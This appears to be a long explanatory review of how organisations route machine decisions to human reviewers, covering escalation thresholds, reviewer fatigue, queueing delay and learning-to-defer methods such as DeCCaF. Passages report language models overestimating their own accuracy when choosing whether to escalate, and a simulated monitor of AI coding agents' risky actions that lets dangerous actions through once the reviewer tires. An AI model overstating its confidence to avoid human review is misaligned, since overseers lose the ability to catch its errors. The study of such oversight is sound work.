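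At the bank, the software accepts 9,447 applications automatically, 42 of them fraudulent. If the skilled analyst with a neutral threshold reviewed them all, the bank would stop about 35 frauds and turn away about 1,490 honest customers. That makes sense only if a fraud does at least 42 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. The analyst could demand much more evidence before overruling an acceptance. With the threshold raised to 1.5, the bank would stop only 13 frauds but turn away just 58 honest customers, and the required ratio would fall to about 4.5. A reviewer's wrong-override rate is therefore partly a matter of instructions. (This assumes that the analyst's skill is the same for low-scoring frauds, which may be harder to recognise.)

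*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler rule for a machine with an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. The machine should pass a case to a person when that chance is below 1 minus the ratio of the labour cost to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the machine should act alone only when it is at least 75% sure. The rule defines the person's answer as correct. If the reviewer instead corrects 90% of the machine's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct answers, the cut-off falls to about 71%, because review prevents fewer errors for the same labour cost.

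The cut-off for sending cases to people is reliable only if the machine estimates its own accuracy well. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments, and the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The accuracy at which they switched from escalating to acting alone also varied, from about 53% to over 90%, and was not consistently higher for larger models.

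Checking can take more time than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which finding an error takes five minutes of searching on average, fixing it takes ten and leaving it in wastes 600 minutes later. A minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding an error if there is one, and each find saves 590 minutes. Checking therefore saves time overall only if the machine's error rate is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, an organisation would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

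### Rare errors are harder to catch

The break-even rule overstates the benefit of review if it uses a catch rate measured when errors were common. Reviewers have less reason to check carefully when the machine is nearly always right, and paying them for results may not help much. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final decisions, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the machine improves.

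Suppose checking a case carefully takes a reviewer 10 cents' worth of effort and raises the chance of catching an error by 50 percentage points. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, careful checking changes the result in one case in 20, so the bonus for a correct result must be at least $2 to make the effort worthwhile. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $20. Planting cases with known errors could reduce this cost, because the organisation could then reward catches directly.

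In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief when it was told that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they were. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond.

### A day with 1,000 decisions

An organisation can send people only the cases where the machine is least certain, but it then has to decide how many to send.

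Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 100 wrong. It can rank them by uncertainty, though imperfectly, so that the n most uncertain cases contain 100 × √(n/1000) of the errors. One reviewer checks these n cases, catches 90% of the errors if there are up to 200 cases, and wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions. Beyond 200 cases, the catch rate for the whole day falls to:

- 0.9 × (1 − 0.001 × (n − 200))

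The net gain in the table is errors caught minus wrong overrides. All figures are rounded, so they don't always subtract exactly.

| Cases reviewed | Machine errors among them | Catch rate | Errors caught | Wrong overrides | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45 | 90% | 40 | 3 | 37 |
| 400 | 63 | 72% | 46 | 7 | 39 |
| 600 | 77 | 54% | 42 | 10 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 18% | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Sending the reviewer 600 cases instead of 400 gives them another 14 errors to find, and they catch about eight. But their catch rate also falls for the 63 errors in the first 400 cases, so they miss 11 that they would have caught with the smaller workload. If the reviewer checks every case, the day ends with 100 errors, the same number as with no review.

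The number of errors caught is highest at 400 cases, but the net gain peaks at about 323 because wrong overrides keep accumulating. A manager who counts only the errors caught will send too many cases to reviewers. From 200 to 400 cases, the net gain stays within three of its maximum of about 40.

If the organisation picks cases at random, only one in ten contains an error. The reviewer catches the most errors, 32, when given 600 cases, but the net gain peaks at about 23, with 500 cases. Ranking cases by uncertainty gives a much better result for about two-thirds of the work.

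### What produces the peak

Some plausible changes to the assumptions move the peak a long way or remove it.

| Change to the example | Best number of cases | Net gain at that number | Net gain if all 1,000 are reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 323 | 40 | 0 |
| Random choice of cases | 500 | 23 | 0 |
| Overloaded reviewer also makes fewer wrong overrides | about 360 | 40 | 14 |
| Overload affects only the later cases | about 820 | 56 | 55 |
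| Catch rate falls only to 80% at 1,000 cases | 1,000 | 62 | 62 |
| Catch rate stays at 90% | 1,000 | 72 | 72 |
| Two reviewers share the cases | 588 | 52 | 45 |
| Four reviewers share the cases | 1,000 | 68 | 68 |

Whether there is a peak depends on how steeply the catch rate falls. The peak disappears if the reviewer still catches more than about 75% of errors at 1,000 cases, which is to miss no more than two and a half times the share missed at 200. In the radiology studies, error rates on busy shifts were perhaps one and a half to two times those on quiet ones, and a decline of that size would leave no peak here. In the example, the share of errors missed rises from 10% to 82%, a far sharper increase than those studies found, although they didn't test a fivefold increase in work.

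Patent offices provide some evidence that reviewers make worse decisions when they have less time per case. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

The order of review also matters. Under the formula, a longer queue lowers the catch rate for every case in the day, as might happen if a reviewer sees the queue in the morning and rushes from the start. If the reviewer starts with the most uncertain cases and tires gradually, cases added at the end don't undo earlier catches, and reviewing all 1,000 is only slightly worse than stopping at 820. An organisation that can't shorten the queue can still limit the harm by putting the most uncertain cases first.

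The effect of overload also depends on how reviewers fail. A reviewer who starts approving everything catches fewer of the machine's errors but also makes fewer wrong overrides. This wastes the reviewer's time, but the decisions are no worse than the machine's. Review is worse than no review only if reviewers keep changing decisions when they can no longer pick the right ones to change.

Adding reviewers raises the peak net gain and moves it closer to reviewing every case, but each extra reviewer adds less. The second adds about 13 to the peak, the third nine and the fourth seven. Hiring may also fall behind because, as Naito points out, staff numbers tend to grow by a steady amount each year while submissions can grow by a percentage. If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays overload by only 2.6 years. This argument applies where anyone can submit work, as with patents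 and academic papers, and Naito has not fitted the model to a real institution.

If the machine can't rank cases by how uncertain it is, overall accuracy still peaks and then falls as more cases go to review, because the reviewer tires, but the peak is lower. The peak disappears only if the reviewer's accuracy also doesn't fall as the workload grows. Reviewing any case then offers the same expected gain, so the organisation should review all of them or none.

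Sending more cases to people can also make decisions worse when reviewers don't tire, if the machine is accurate enough. In the example, the machine is wrong on about 5% of even its most confident decisions, well above the break-even rate of 2.2%. If it made 40 errors a day instead of 100, with the same quality of ranking, it would be wrong on only 2% of them, and even a tireless reviewer should stop at about 850 cases.

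### Evidence that machines can rank their errors

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, found that errors were lowest when doctors handled some cases and an algorithm handled the others. They used photographs of the retina, each graded by several doctors for damage caused by diabetes. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone about 4%. When the algorithm took the cases it was best suited to and doctors took the rest, the error rate fell to about 3.5%.

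The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images and many on a small group, so doctors were most useful on that group. Leaving the easy images to the algorithm also freed doctors to give several opinions on the hard ones. Tiredness played no part in this result. Raghu and colleagues combined grades that doctors had already given, so the result doesn't show how doctors would do with a full day of only hard cases. They also tried many splits and reported the best, which may slightly overstate the gain on new images.

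Language models' answers can often be ranked by how likely they are to be right, too. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a method for estimating that likelihood. The 35% to 43% of answers with the highest scores contained only 9% of all errors, whereas the surest 40% in the worked example contain about 23%. Yet 10% to 12% of the high-scoring answers were still wrong. If a reviewer corrects 90% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones, and both kinds of error are equally bad, those answers would be worth reviewing as well, if someone had time.

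*Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses a second model to estimate how confident an AI agent should be in each action. Accepting only the half with the highest confidence scores raised accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage points on three sets of tasks. On another set, the scores were no better than chance at identifying wrong steps. An organisation therefore needs to test the scores on its own cases before using them to decide which cases people review.

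### A simulated reviewer of AI agents

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, looks for the same kind of peak by simulating the review of AI coding agents' actions. The simulation uses 125 actions, such as installing software or deleting files, 83 of which Turan labelled as needing approval or blocking. A program scores each action's risk, lets the low-scoring ones run and escalates the rest to a reviewer.

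The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
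| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best escalation rate was never 100%. Escalating a harmless action uses up the reviewer's attention, leaving them more tired when a dangerous one arrives. When Turan treated escalation as a perfect safeguard and penalized missed dangers heavily, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the peak follows directly from it. The simulation is useful for working out the consequences of fatigue, but it involved no people, so it is not evidence that real reviewers tire in this way. In a separate part of the work, three reviewers, all language models playing cautious, pragmatic and strict roles, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. The pragmatic one called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45.

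The rates of 64% to 72% are also a poor guide for everyday use. Two-thirds of the actions in the test set were dangerous, because Turan chose hard cases. Most actions a coding agent takes in a normal day are harmless, so the best escalation rate would probably be much lower. The simulation also leaves out the harm of refusing safe actions, and counting it would lower the best rate further.

### Waiting time

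Sending more cases to people can also do harm through delay, even if reviewers never tire. Each case sent to a person delays the cases behind it, and in the meantime a fraudulent payment may go through or a patient may wait longer for a diagnosis.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check AI output. Let ρ be the share of working time that the reviewer is busy, m the average time per case, and v the variance of that time divided by its mean squared. If cases arrive at random, the average wait before a review starts is:

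- ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) / 2 × m

If the reviewer in the worked example works 480 minutes a day and averages one minute per case, with v equal to 1, the average wait is n / (480 − n) minutes.

| Cases a day | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 320 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 400 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 440 | 92% | 11 minutes |
| 460 | 96% | 23 minutes |
| 470 | 98% | 47 minutes |

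These are long-run averages, and they assume that unfinished cases carry over to the next day. At 480 or more cases a day, the queue keeps growing, so the wait has no stable average. The reviewer's idle time, a sixth of the day, keeps the average wait at five minutes, and filling it with more cases would make the wait longer. Two reviewers sharing a queue of 800 cases a day would each be as busy as one handling 400 alone, but the average wait would be only 2.3 minutes.

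Delay is another reason to limit the number of cases sent to people. Raising the number from 320 to 400 a day catches less than one extra error a day and adds nearly 23 hours of total waiting across all cases. At 600 cases a day, the backlog grows by 120 a day unless the reviewer cuts the time per case to 48 seconds, and hurrying is one likely reason the catch rate falls.

Errors that reviewers miss can lengthen the queue further if they come back as repair work. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, AI cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but a few tasks return later and take hours. By their formula, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42 for a team that would be busy half the time without AI. It falls from about five hours to three for a team that would be busy 90% of the time, because the time saved matters more when a team has little slack.

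Congestion also gives reviewers a reason to check less. In the same model, a sensible reviewer skips drafts whose risk of error is below a cut-off, and the cut-off rises as the queue grows. In one example, it rises from about 11% to 33% when risky drafts become more common, so the reviewer lets more doubtful drafts through without checking them.

Online platforms typically use fixed cut-offs to decide which posts people review, however long the queue is. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose sending reviewers fewer posts as the backlog grows, and prove that such a policy does better in their model than leaving everything to the machine or sending everything to people. But this approach works only if some cases can safely go without review. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, show that if safety standards require more reviews than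 the staff can complete, no method of choosing cases will help. Unless the organisation hires more reviewers or accepts fewer cases, it will break its own standards or the queue will grow without end.

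## How can cases be matched to reviewers with different skills and limited time?

When reviewers differ in skill and have little time, each should get the cases where they improve most on whoever would otherwise decide. A case should therefore sometimes go to someone other than its best reviewer, who may be more useful on another case. Software can work out these assignments if it has good estimates of how likely each reviewer is to be right on each case. Those estimates are the main weakness of these methods, and much of the evidence for the methods comes from simulated reviewers.

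### From doubtful cases to particular people

Alves and colleagues trace rejection learning, the simplest form of deferral, back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of d, the machine should send a reviewer any case where its confidence is below 1 − d. This rule assumes the reviewer is always right, so it makes no difference which reviewer gets the case.

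In 2018 Madras, Pitassi and Zemel included the person's mistakes in the machine's training, and called the approach learning to defer. They trained a classifier, which decides cases, together with a rejector, which chooses whether to pass a case on. Both aim to minimise the errors of the whole system:

- system error = share of cases the machine keeps and gets wrong + share it passes on and the person gets wrong

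This quantity is hard to minimise directly, because a decision jumps from right to wrong while training works by small improvements. Researchers replace it with a smooth formula called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it with unlimited data leads to the best possible rule. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that the 2018 surrogate was not consistent and proposed one that was. Verma and Nalisnick then found that the new surrogate gave unreliable estimates of how likely the person was to be right. A bank needs good estimates of this kind to compare its analysts.

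Keswani and colleagues extended learning to defer to teams in 2021, and Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick published the first consistent surrogate losses for teams in 2023. Their one-versus-all method uses a separate predictor for each reviewer to estimate whether that reviewer would get the case right.

If nobody's time is limited, the best rule for a team is simple. Let p₀(x) be the machine's chance of being right on case x, and pⱼ(x) the chance for reviewer j. Then:

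- the machine decides case x if p₀(x) is higher than every pⱼ(x)
- otherwise, the reviewer with the highest pⱼ(x) decides it

If the same person is the best choice for every case, this rule does not determine which cases that person should take first or who should take the rest.

### Four cases and two reviewers

Suppose reviewers A and B each have time for one case, and the machine can take any number. The table shows the chance that each reviewer and the machine would be right, and how much each reviewer would improve on the machine.

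| Case | Machine | A | B | A's gain over the machine | B's gain over the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.35 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | +0.02 | −0.05 |

A is the best choice for every case. With unlimited time, A would decide all four and get 3.77 right on average, compared with 3.05 for the machine alone.

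Now suppose software takes the cases in order and gives each to the best decision-maker still available. Case 1 goes to A, case 2 to the machine, case 3 to B and case 4 to the machine. The expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.70 + 0.85 + 0.95 = 3.45.

The best assignment gives case 1 to B and case 2 to A, and leaves the others to the machine. It gets 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.95 = 3.55 decisions right. The same two reviews add 0.50 correct decisions to the machine's total instead of 0.40.

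Economists call this principle comparative advantage. A is better than B by 5 points on case 1 and by 30 points on case 2. Using A on case 1 would waste most of A's skill, because B is nearly as good there. Case 1 therefore goes to B, the weaker reviewer, even though it is the hardest case for the machine.

### What one more review is worth

If A had time for a second case, A could take case 3, which would add 0.15 correct decisions. If B had the extra time instead, B would take case 3 and add only 0.05. A manager who can free time for one more review should therefore free A's time, unless A's time costs more than three times as much as B's.

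Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that such values lead to a general rule. Each decision-maker a has a shadow price λₐ, which reflects how scarce their time is. If pₐ(x) is the chance that a gets case x right, the best assignment gives each case to whoever has the highest value of:

- pₐ(x) − λₐ

In the example, prices of 0.18 for A, 0.08 for B and zero for the machine work:

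| Case | Machine | A − 0.18 | B − 0.08 | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.82 | B |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.52 | A |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | Machine |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.82 | Machine |

A's price must lie between 0.15, the gain from giving A another case, and 0.20, the loss if A were away. Once the prices are known, software can assign each case as it arrives. But the right prices depend on the day's cases and on who is at work. Alves and colleagues object to methods that build a fixed price for each reviewer into the training, because people take days off and work different shifts.

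Matching can help even when the reviewer is worse than the machine on average. Suppose an analyst beats the model by 20 points on 30% of alerts, trails it by 10 points on the other 70%, and has time for 30% of alerts. The analyst's overall accuracy is one point lower than the model's. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the gain from matching over random assignment when, as here, there is just enough time for every case to go to the better decision-maker:

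- gain = (1 − α) × p₁ × g₁ + α × p₂ × g₂

Here α is the share of cases the analyst handles, p₁ is the share where the analyst is better than the model, and g₁ is the analyst's average advantage on those cases. p₂ and g₂ are the corresponding values for the model. The gain from matching over random assignment is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 6.3 points. Compared with using the model alone, random assignment would make the bank slightly less accurate, while matching would make it 6 points more accurate.

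Wu and colleagues found that matching beat random assignment at every division of the work they tried, including when a person and a neural network shared the task of classifying noisy photographs. The pair didn't always beat its better member, because a fixed quota can force cases onto the weaker one. In a test with two machine classifiers, assigning tasks in batches of 100 worked slightly better than assigning them one by one, because the software could compare cases before assigning them. However, early cases have to wait for the batch to fill.

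### How DeCCaF works

DeCCaF, the deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework, applies these ideas to fraud alerts. Alves and colleagues developed it at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The framework has three parts.

The first is a classifier that estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent. If the estimate is 80%, an automatic rejection has an 80% chance of being right and an automatic acceptance has a 20% chance.

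The second part, the human expertise model, estimates the chance that a particular analyst would judge a particular application correctly. Standard methods for teams assume that every analyst has judged every training case, but a bank's records usually contain only one analyst's decision per alert. DeCCaF needs only that decision and the right answer. It trains a single model for the whole team, with the analyst's identity as an input so that the model can learn how individuals differ. If most analysts miss a type of fraud, the model can learn this from their combined records, even if each has seen only a few examples. The model can also include the fraud score if analysts see it, since the score may influence them.

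Both models take account of the cost of errors by giving costlier cases more weight in training. In the main setting, a missed fraud costs 1 and a wrongful refusal 0.057, or about one-eighteenth as much. For an application with a 10% chance of fraud, the weighted chance is:

- (0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.057) = 66%

The classifier rejects applications with a weighted chance of fraud above 50%, so it rejects this one even though the application is probably honest. In effect, it rejects any application with more than about a 5.4% chance of fraud.

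The third part assigns the cases. It takes a batch, such as a day's alerts, and the number of cases each analyst can handle that day. For each case it can accept automatically, reject automatically or choose one of the analysts. Let P(i, a) be the estimated chance that option a is right for case i, and let A(i, a) be 1 if the software chooses that option and 0 if it doesn't. The software then looks for the choices that:

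- maximise the sum of P(i, a) × A(i, a) over all cases and options
- choose exactly one option for each case
- give each analyst the number of cases set for that day

The last condition can also set a maximum instead of a fixed quota. Since the bank applies the quotas only at this stage, it doesn't have to retrain anything when an analyst is ill.

The published formula has "arg min", which minimises the sum, but the text describes maximising the chance of correct decisions. As written, the formula would favour the reviewers most likely to be wrong, so "arg min" is almost certainly a misprint.

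The sum also treats every case as equally important. The weighted estimates work for choosing between options on a single case, but not for deciding which of two cases should get a good analyst. With the costs above, a ten-point rise in the weighted chance of being right is worth about seven times as much on an application with a 50% chance of fraud as on one with a 2% chance. The formula counts the two rises equally, so it can assign an analyst to a case where little is at stake. Multiplying each case's terms by its average cost weight would correct this.

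DeCCaF uses CP-SAT, a Google solver that runs several search strategies at once, to look for the best assignment. Alves and colleagues found no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds. As described here, the task is a transportation problem, a standard type that simpler methods can solve exactly. A general solver is more useful if the bank adds other rules, such as requiring two independent reviews for some alerts.

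### The fraud experiment

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a million synthetic bank applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. One model raised alerts, which were divided among nine synthetic analysts and a second classifier. A formula set each analyst's chance of error from the application's details and the alert model's score, weighted differently for each analyst. The researchers trained DeCCaF on about 2,900 past decisions by each analyst on randomly assigned alerts.

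They tested six scenarios, combining two alert levels with three costs for a wrongful refusal. Each scenario had 25 variations, made from five random case histories and five ways of dividing the work. The classifier handled about a tenth of the alerts, as did each analyst. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1.

| Honest applicants flagged | Cost of a wrongful refusal | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-versus-all | DeCCaF |
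|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The paper reports an average cost reduction of 8.4% without naming the comparison. The comparison is probably with one-versus-all, since the rounded costs give an average reduction of about 8.8% against that method and 12.6% against random assignment. In the second scenario, which resembles the bank in the earlier examples, DeCCaF lowers the cost by 0.6 per 100 alerts compared with random assignment. For 553 alerts a month, that is equivalent to about three missed frauds.

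In the first scenario, DeCCaF beat one-versus-all in only 13 of the 25 variations and random assignment in 14, so the result was inconclusive. In each of the other five scenarios, it beat one-versus-all in at least 19. The paper's significance test treats the 25 variations in a scenario as independent, but they all share the same team of analysts, so the test overstates the evidence that DeCCaF would also win with a different team.

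The experiment also doesn't show which part of DeCCaF produced the saving. One-versus-all uses a separate model for each analyst, but it also assigns cases differently, giving each alert to the analyst with the highest score, or to the next highest if that analyst has no capacity left. This is much like serving cases in order, which lost 0.10 correct decisions in the four-case example. Alves and colleagues attribute the saving to DeCCaF's shared model of the team, but the two methods were about equally good at predicting when an analyst would be right. Much of the saving may therefore come from considering all the cases together.

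### Would it work with real analysts?

Random assignment also cost less than the classifier alone in every scenario, but this is weak evidence for human review because Alves and colleagues set the analysts' skill themselves. They drew each analyst's average cost from a range centred on the classifier's, and capped it at 70% of the cost of rejecting every alert. In some scenarios the classifier did hardly better than rejecting every alert, so the cap made nearly all the analysts better than the classifier.

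The synthetic analysts' chance of error on a given alert also stays the same no matter how many alerts they have handled. Real reviewers tire and learn, but DeCCaF estimates their errors from past data, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes. In DeCCaF, an analyst's workload affects only the quota. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* is one attempt to let accuracy change during the day.

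The models sometimes could not predict the errors of even these simplified analysts. In the two scenarios with the lowest cost for a wrongful refusal, they did worse than chance, tending to score an analyst's wrong decisions higher than the right ones. Yet in one of those scenarios, DeCCaF's total cost was 15% lower than that of one-versus-all. Alves and colleagues explain that a system can still gain by choosing well which alerts to leave to the classifier, whose accuracy was easier to predict. A low total cost therefore does not prove that the software can match cases to the right analysts.

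DeCCaF also needs data on whether each past application was fraudulent, which a real bank lacks for most of those it rejected. If the bank trains DeCCaF only on accepted applications, the model will learn about the frauds the analysts missed but almost nothing about the honest customers they turned away. The accuracy estimates would then be wrong, and more data of the same kind couldn't fix them.

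### When more reviewers make the machine worse

Adding a reviewer to the team shouldn't lower the best achievable accuracy, since the software can ignore the newcomer. But Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that standard training can produce a worse system as the team grows.

The trouble arises when one network learns both to decide cases and to choose reviewers. Its training in effect divides 100% among all the options, in proportion to each one's chance of being right. Suppose an application has a 70% chance of being fraudulent, and every analyst would judge it correctly 90% of the time. The shares for the machine's two possible answers are then:

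| Analysts | Share for "reject" | Share for "accept" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| One | 36.8% | 15.8% | 21 points |
| Nine | 7.7% | 3.3% | 4.4 points |

With nine analysts, the two answers look almost equally good, so the network has trouble learning which is right. The classifier gets worse, and the whole system can too, even though more expertise is available.

Liu and colleagues propose a method called PiCCE. For each training case, it counts only one of the reviewers who were right, the one to whom the network currently assigns the most confidence. With this method, the gap in the example stays at 20 points or more, however large the team is.

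One test added synthetic experts on dog breeds to a system that classifies photographs. Going from four experts to 20 raised the error rate from 42.7% to 48.0% with one standard training formula, and from 45.8% to 66.6% with the one-versus-all formula. With PiCCE, the rates hardly changed and ended at 41.3% and 42.3%. The increase was smaller with people who had labelled microscope images of mouse bone. Going from two people to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% with the first formula, while PiCCE lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4%.

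DeCCaF avoids this fault because it trains its classifier separately. But with a larger team, the same number of alerts provides fewer decisions per analyst to learn from.

### Training with missing opinions

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made these methods less dependent on complete records. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, treat a missing opinion as something to estimate. Their method resembles Dawid and Skene's algorithm for unknown answers, except that the right answers are known and some reviewers' opinions are not. It repeats two steps:

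1. Use the current model of each reviewer to estimate the missing opinions, and estimate who should decide each case.
2. Retrain the models on the known opinions and the estimates, weighting each estimate by its probability.

Nguyen and colleagues scored each method by its accuracy averaged over every division of work between machine and people. With two simulated reviewers and no missing opinions, the score was 75.4%. With 70% of opinions missing, their method scored 71.2%, compared with 67.7% for a simple method that uses only the available opinions.

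The results with real people were less straightforward. Eight people had labelled the images of mouse bone, and the new method scored 83.5% with 30% of their opinions missing, compared with 79.6% for the standard method with none missing. The missing data is unlikely to have helped in itself. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the people's accuracy differed between the training and test images, so a system with complete records could rely too heavily on whoever had done best in training, just as a bank could rely too heavily on last year's best analyst.

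If expert opinions cost money, an organisation can also choose which ones to buy. The algorithm in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) asks at most one expert about each training case. It keeps a set of assignment rules that still fit the data. For each case, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to request that expert's answer when the remaining rules disagree strongly about that expert.

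On ten public datasets, this method was as accurate as asking every expert but used less than 40% of the questions. Much of the reduction comes from the limit of one question per case, which cuts the number by 90% when there are ten experts. The experts were also synthetic, and each was always right about one category and guessed on the others, so their strengths were much easier to discover than a real analyst's.

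A new analyst has no past decisions that a system could use to match them to cases. Standard methods need retraining when the team changes, but *Learning to Defer to a Population* describes a system that adapts to an unfamiliar reviewer from a small set of that person's decisions. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a later method that uses similarly small samples and doesn't need expert opinions on the whole training set. A bank could have every new analyst judge the same few dozen old files, though this would give only a rough picture of their strengths.

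### Specialists and extra information

Software that assigns cases can also overlook a specialist. If one analyst is the best choice for most alerts, a system can do fairly well by always choosing that person, and may never learn that a colleague is better at a rare type of fraud. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, call this expert imbalance. Their method trains the system to prefer the right expert by a clear margin, which differs for each expert so that rarely chosen ones are not overlooked. It outperformed existing methods on image and language tasks, but the experts in those tests were all AI models.

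This problem differs from overwork. A quota would make the software assign some cases to the specialist, but they might be the wrong ones.

Which reviewer is best may also depend on the information they get. An analyst who is mediocre with the application alone might be the best choice after a phone call to the applicant's employer. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) have the software choose the reviewer and the information together, picking the pair with the lowest expected cost of error plus the fees for both.

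They show that a natural shortcut, multiplying a training formula for choosing the reviewer by one for choosing the information, can pick the wrong reviewer. Suppose the first analyst has an expected cost of 0.10 without the phone call and 0.90 with it, while the second costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first analyst with no call. In one version of the shortcut, each analyst's score is twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The software picks the second analyst, who has the lower score, because the first analyst's score includes the high cost of a call that the best choice avoids.

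### Fairness to the best reviewer

Assigning cases to make the best use of everyone's skill can be unfair to the most skilled reviewers. Nguyen and colleagues point out that radiologists typically earn a fixed salary, so a system that favours accuracy gives the best of them more work for no extra pay. They also mention a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50.

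*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) describes a method that can set a minimum and maximum share of cases for each person during training. Other ways of controlling the shares were unreliable. When a penalty was added to the training formula to make the machine take 20% of the cases, a weak penalty gave it none and a strong one gave it all of them. Another common approach trains the system first and adjusts its cut-off afterwards, but this requires seeing all the cases before deciding any. The paper adds that the results of these adjustments depend on the limit in force during training, which makes comparisons between methods unreliable.

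Nguyen and colleagues used three experts' labels for tissue images to measure the loss from sharing work evenly. The experts were 91%, 87% and 99% accurate.

| | Expert 1 (91%) | Expert 2 (87%) | Expert 3 (99%) | Machine (82%) | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on shares | 17% | 12% | 46% | 25% | 97.4% |
| Roughly equal shares | 26% | 23% | 26% | 24% | 96.4% |

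They consider the difference small and recommend equal shares. But the error rate rises from 2.6% to 3.7%, about 40% more errors, which a hospital might not consider small. They also argue that overwork could cancel the advantage of giving the best expert more cases. Expert 3's accuracy would have to fall by about 2.3 points under the heavier load to do that, which would more than triple that person's errors. The radiology studies found error rates perhaps one and a half to two times as high on busy shifts, so tiredness alone probably wouldn't cancel the advantage. The case for equal shares therefore rests mainly on fairness and the risk of misjudging which expert is best. With the images of mouse bone, equal shares gave better results overall.

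Matching also distorts the reviewers' records. In the four-case example, A would be right 94% of the time on a random mix of cases and B 81%. Under the best assignment, each takes a case with a 90% chance of success. If the software kept assigning cases like these, their records would look equally good, and a manager who set pay by those records would underpay A. Alves and colleagues warn that a highly skilled analyst who receives the hardest cases could even look worse than other analysts.

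They suggest occasionally giving every analyst randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide fresh training data as people change. If the bank's three analysts shared the 553 alerts equally and a tenth were random, each would get about 18 random alerts a month. This reduces accuracy only slightly, but as with seeded cases, it would take most of a year to learn much about any one analyst.

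## How can allocation adapt when reviewers tire, queues grow and skills are unknown?

Software can adapt by weighing each case against the ones that will follow it. Sending a case to a person uses time and attention that a later case may need more, but the result also shows how good that person, or the machine, is at such cases. Researchers have found good rules for handling tiredness, queues and unknown skills separately. No method yet handles all three, and most tests use reviewers who are either simulated or always right.

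The basic deferral rule compares the machine and the person on the current case and does not account for later cases. DeCCaF, the framework for assigning fraud alerts, plans a whole day's batch, but it assumes that an analyst reviews the fortieth alert as carefully as the first.

### One more case for a tiring reviewer

FALCON, the method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assigns each case to the person or the machine based on the case itself and the number of cases the person has already handled in the session. Together these form the state. The count rises by one only when the person gets the case. This is a Markov decision process, because each choice affects both the immediate result and the state for the next choice.

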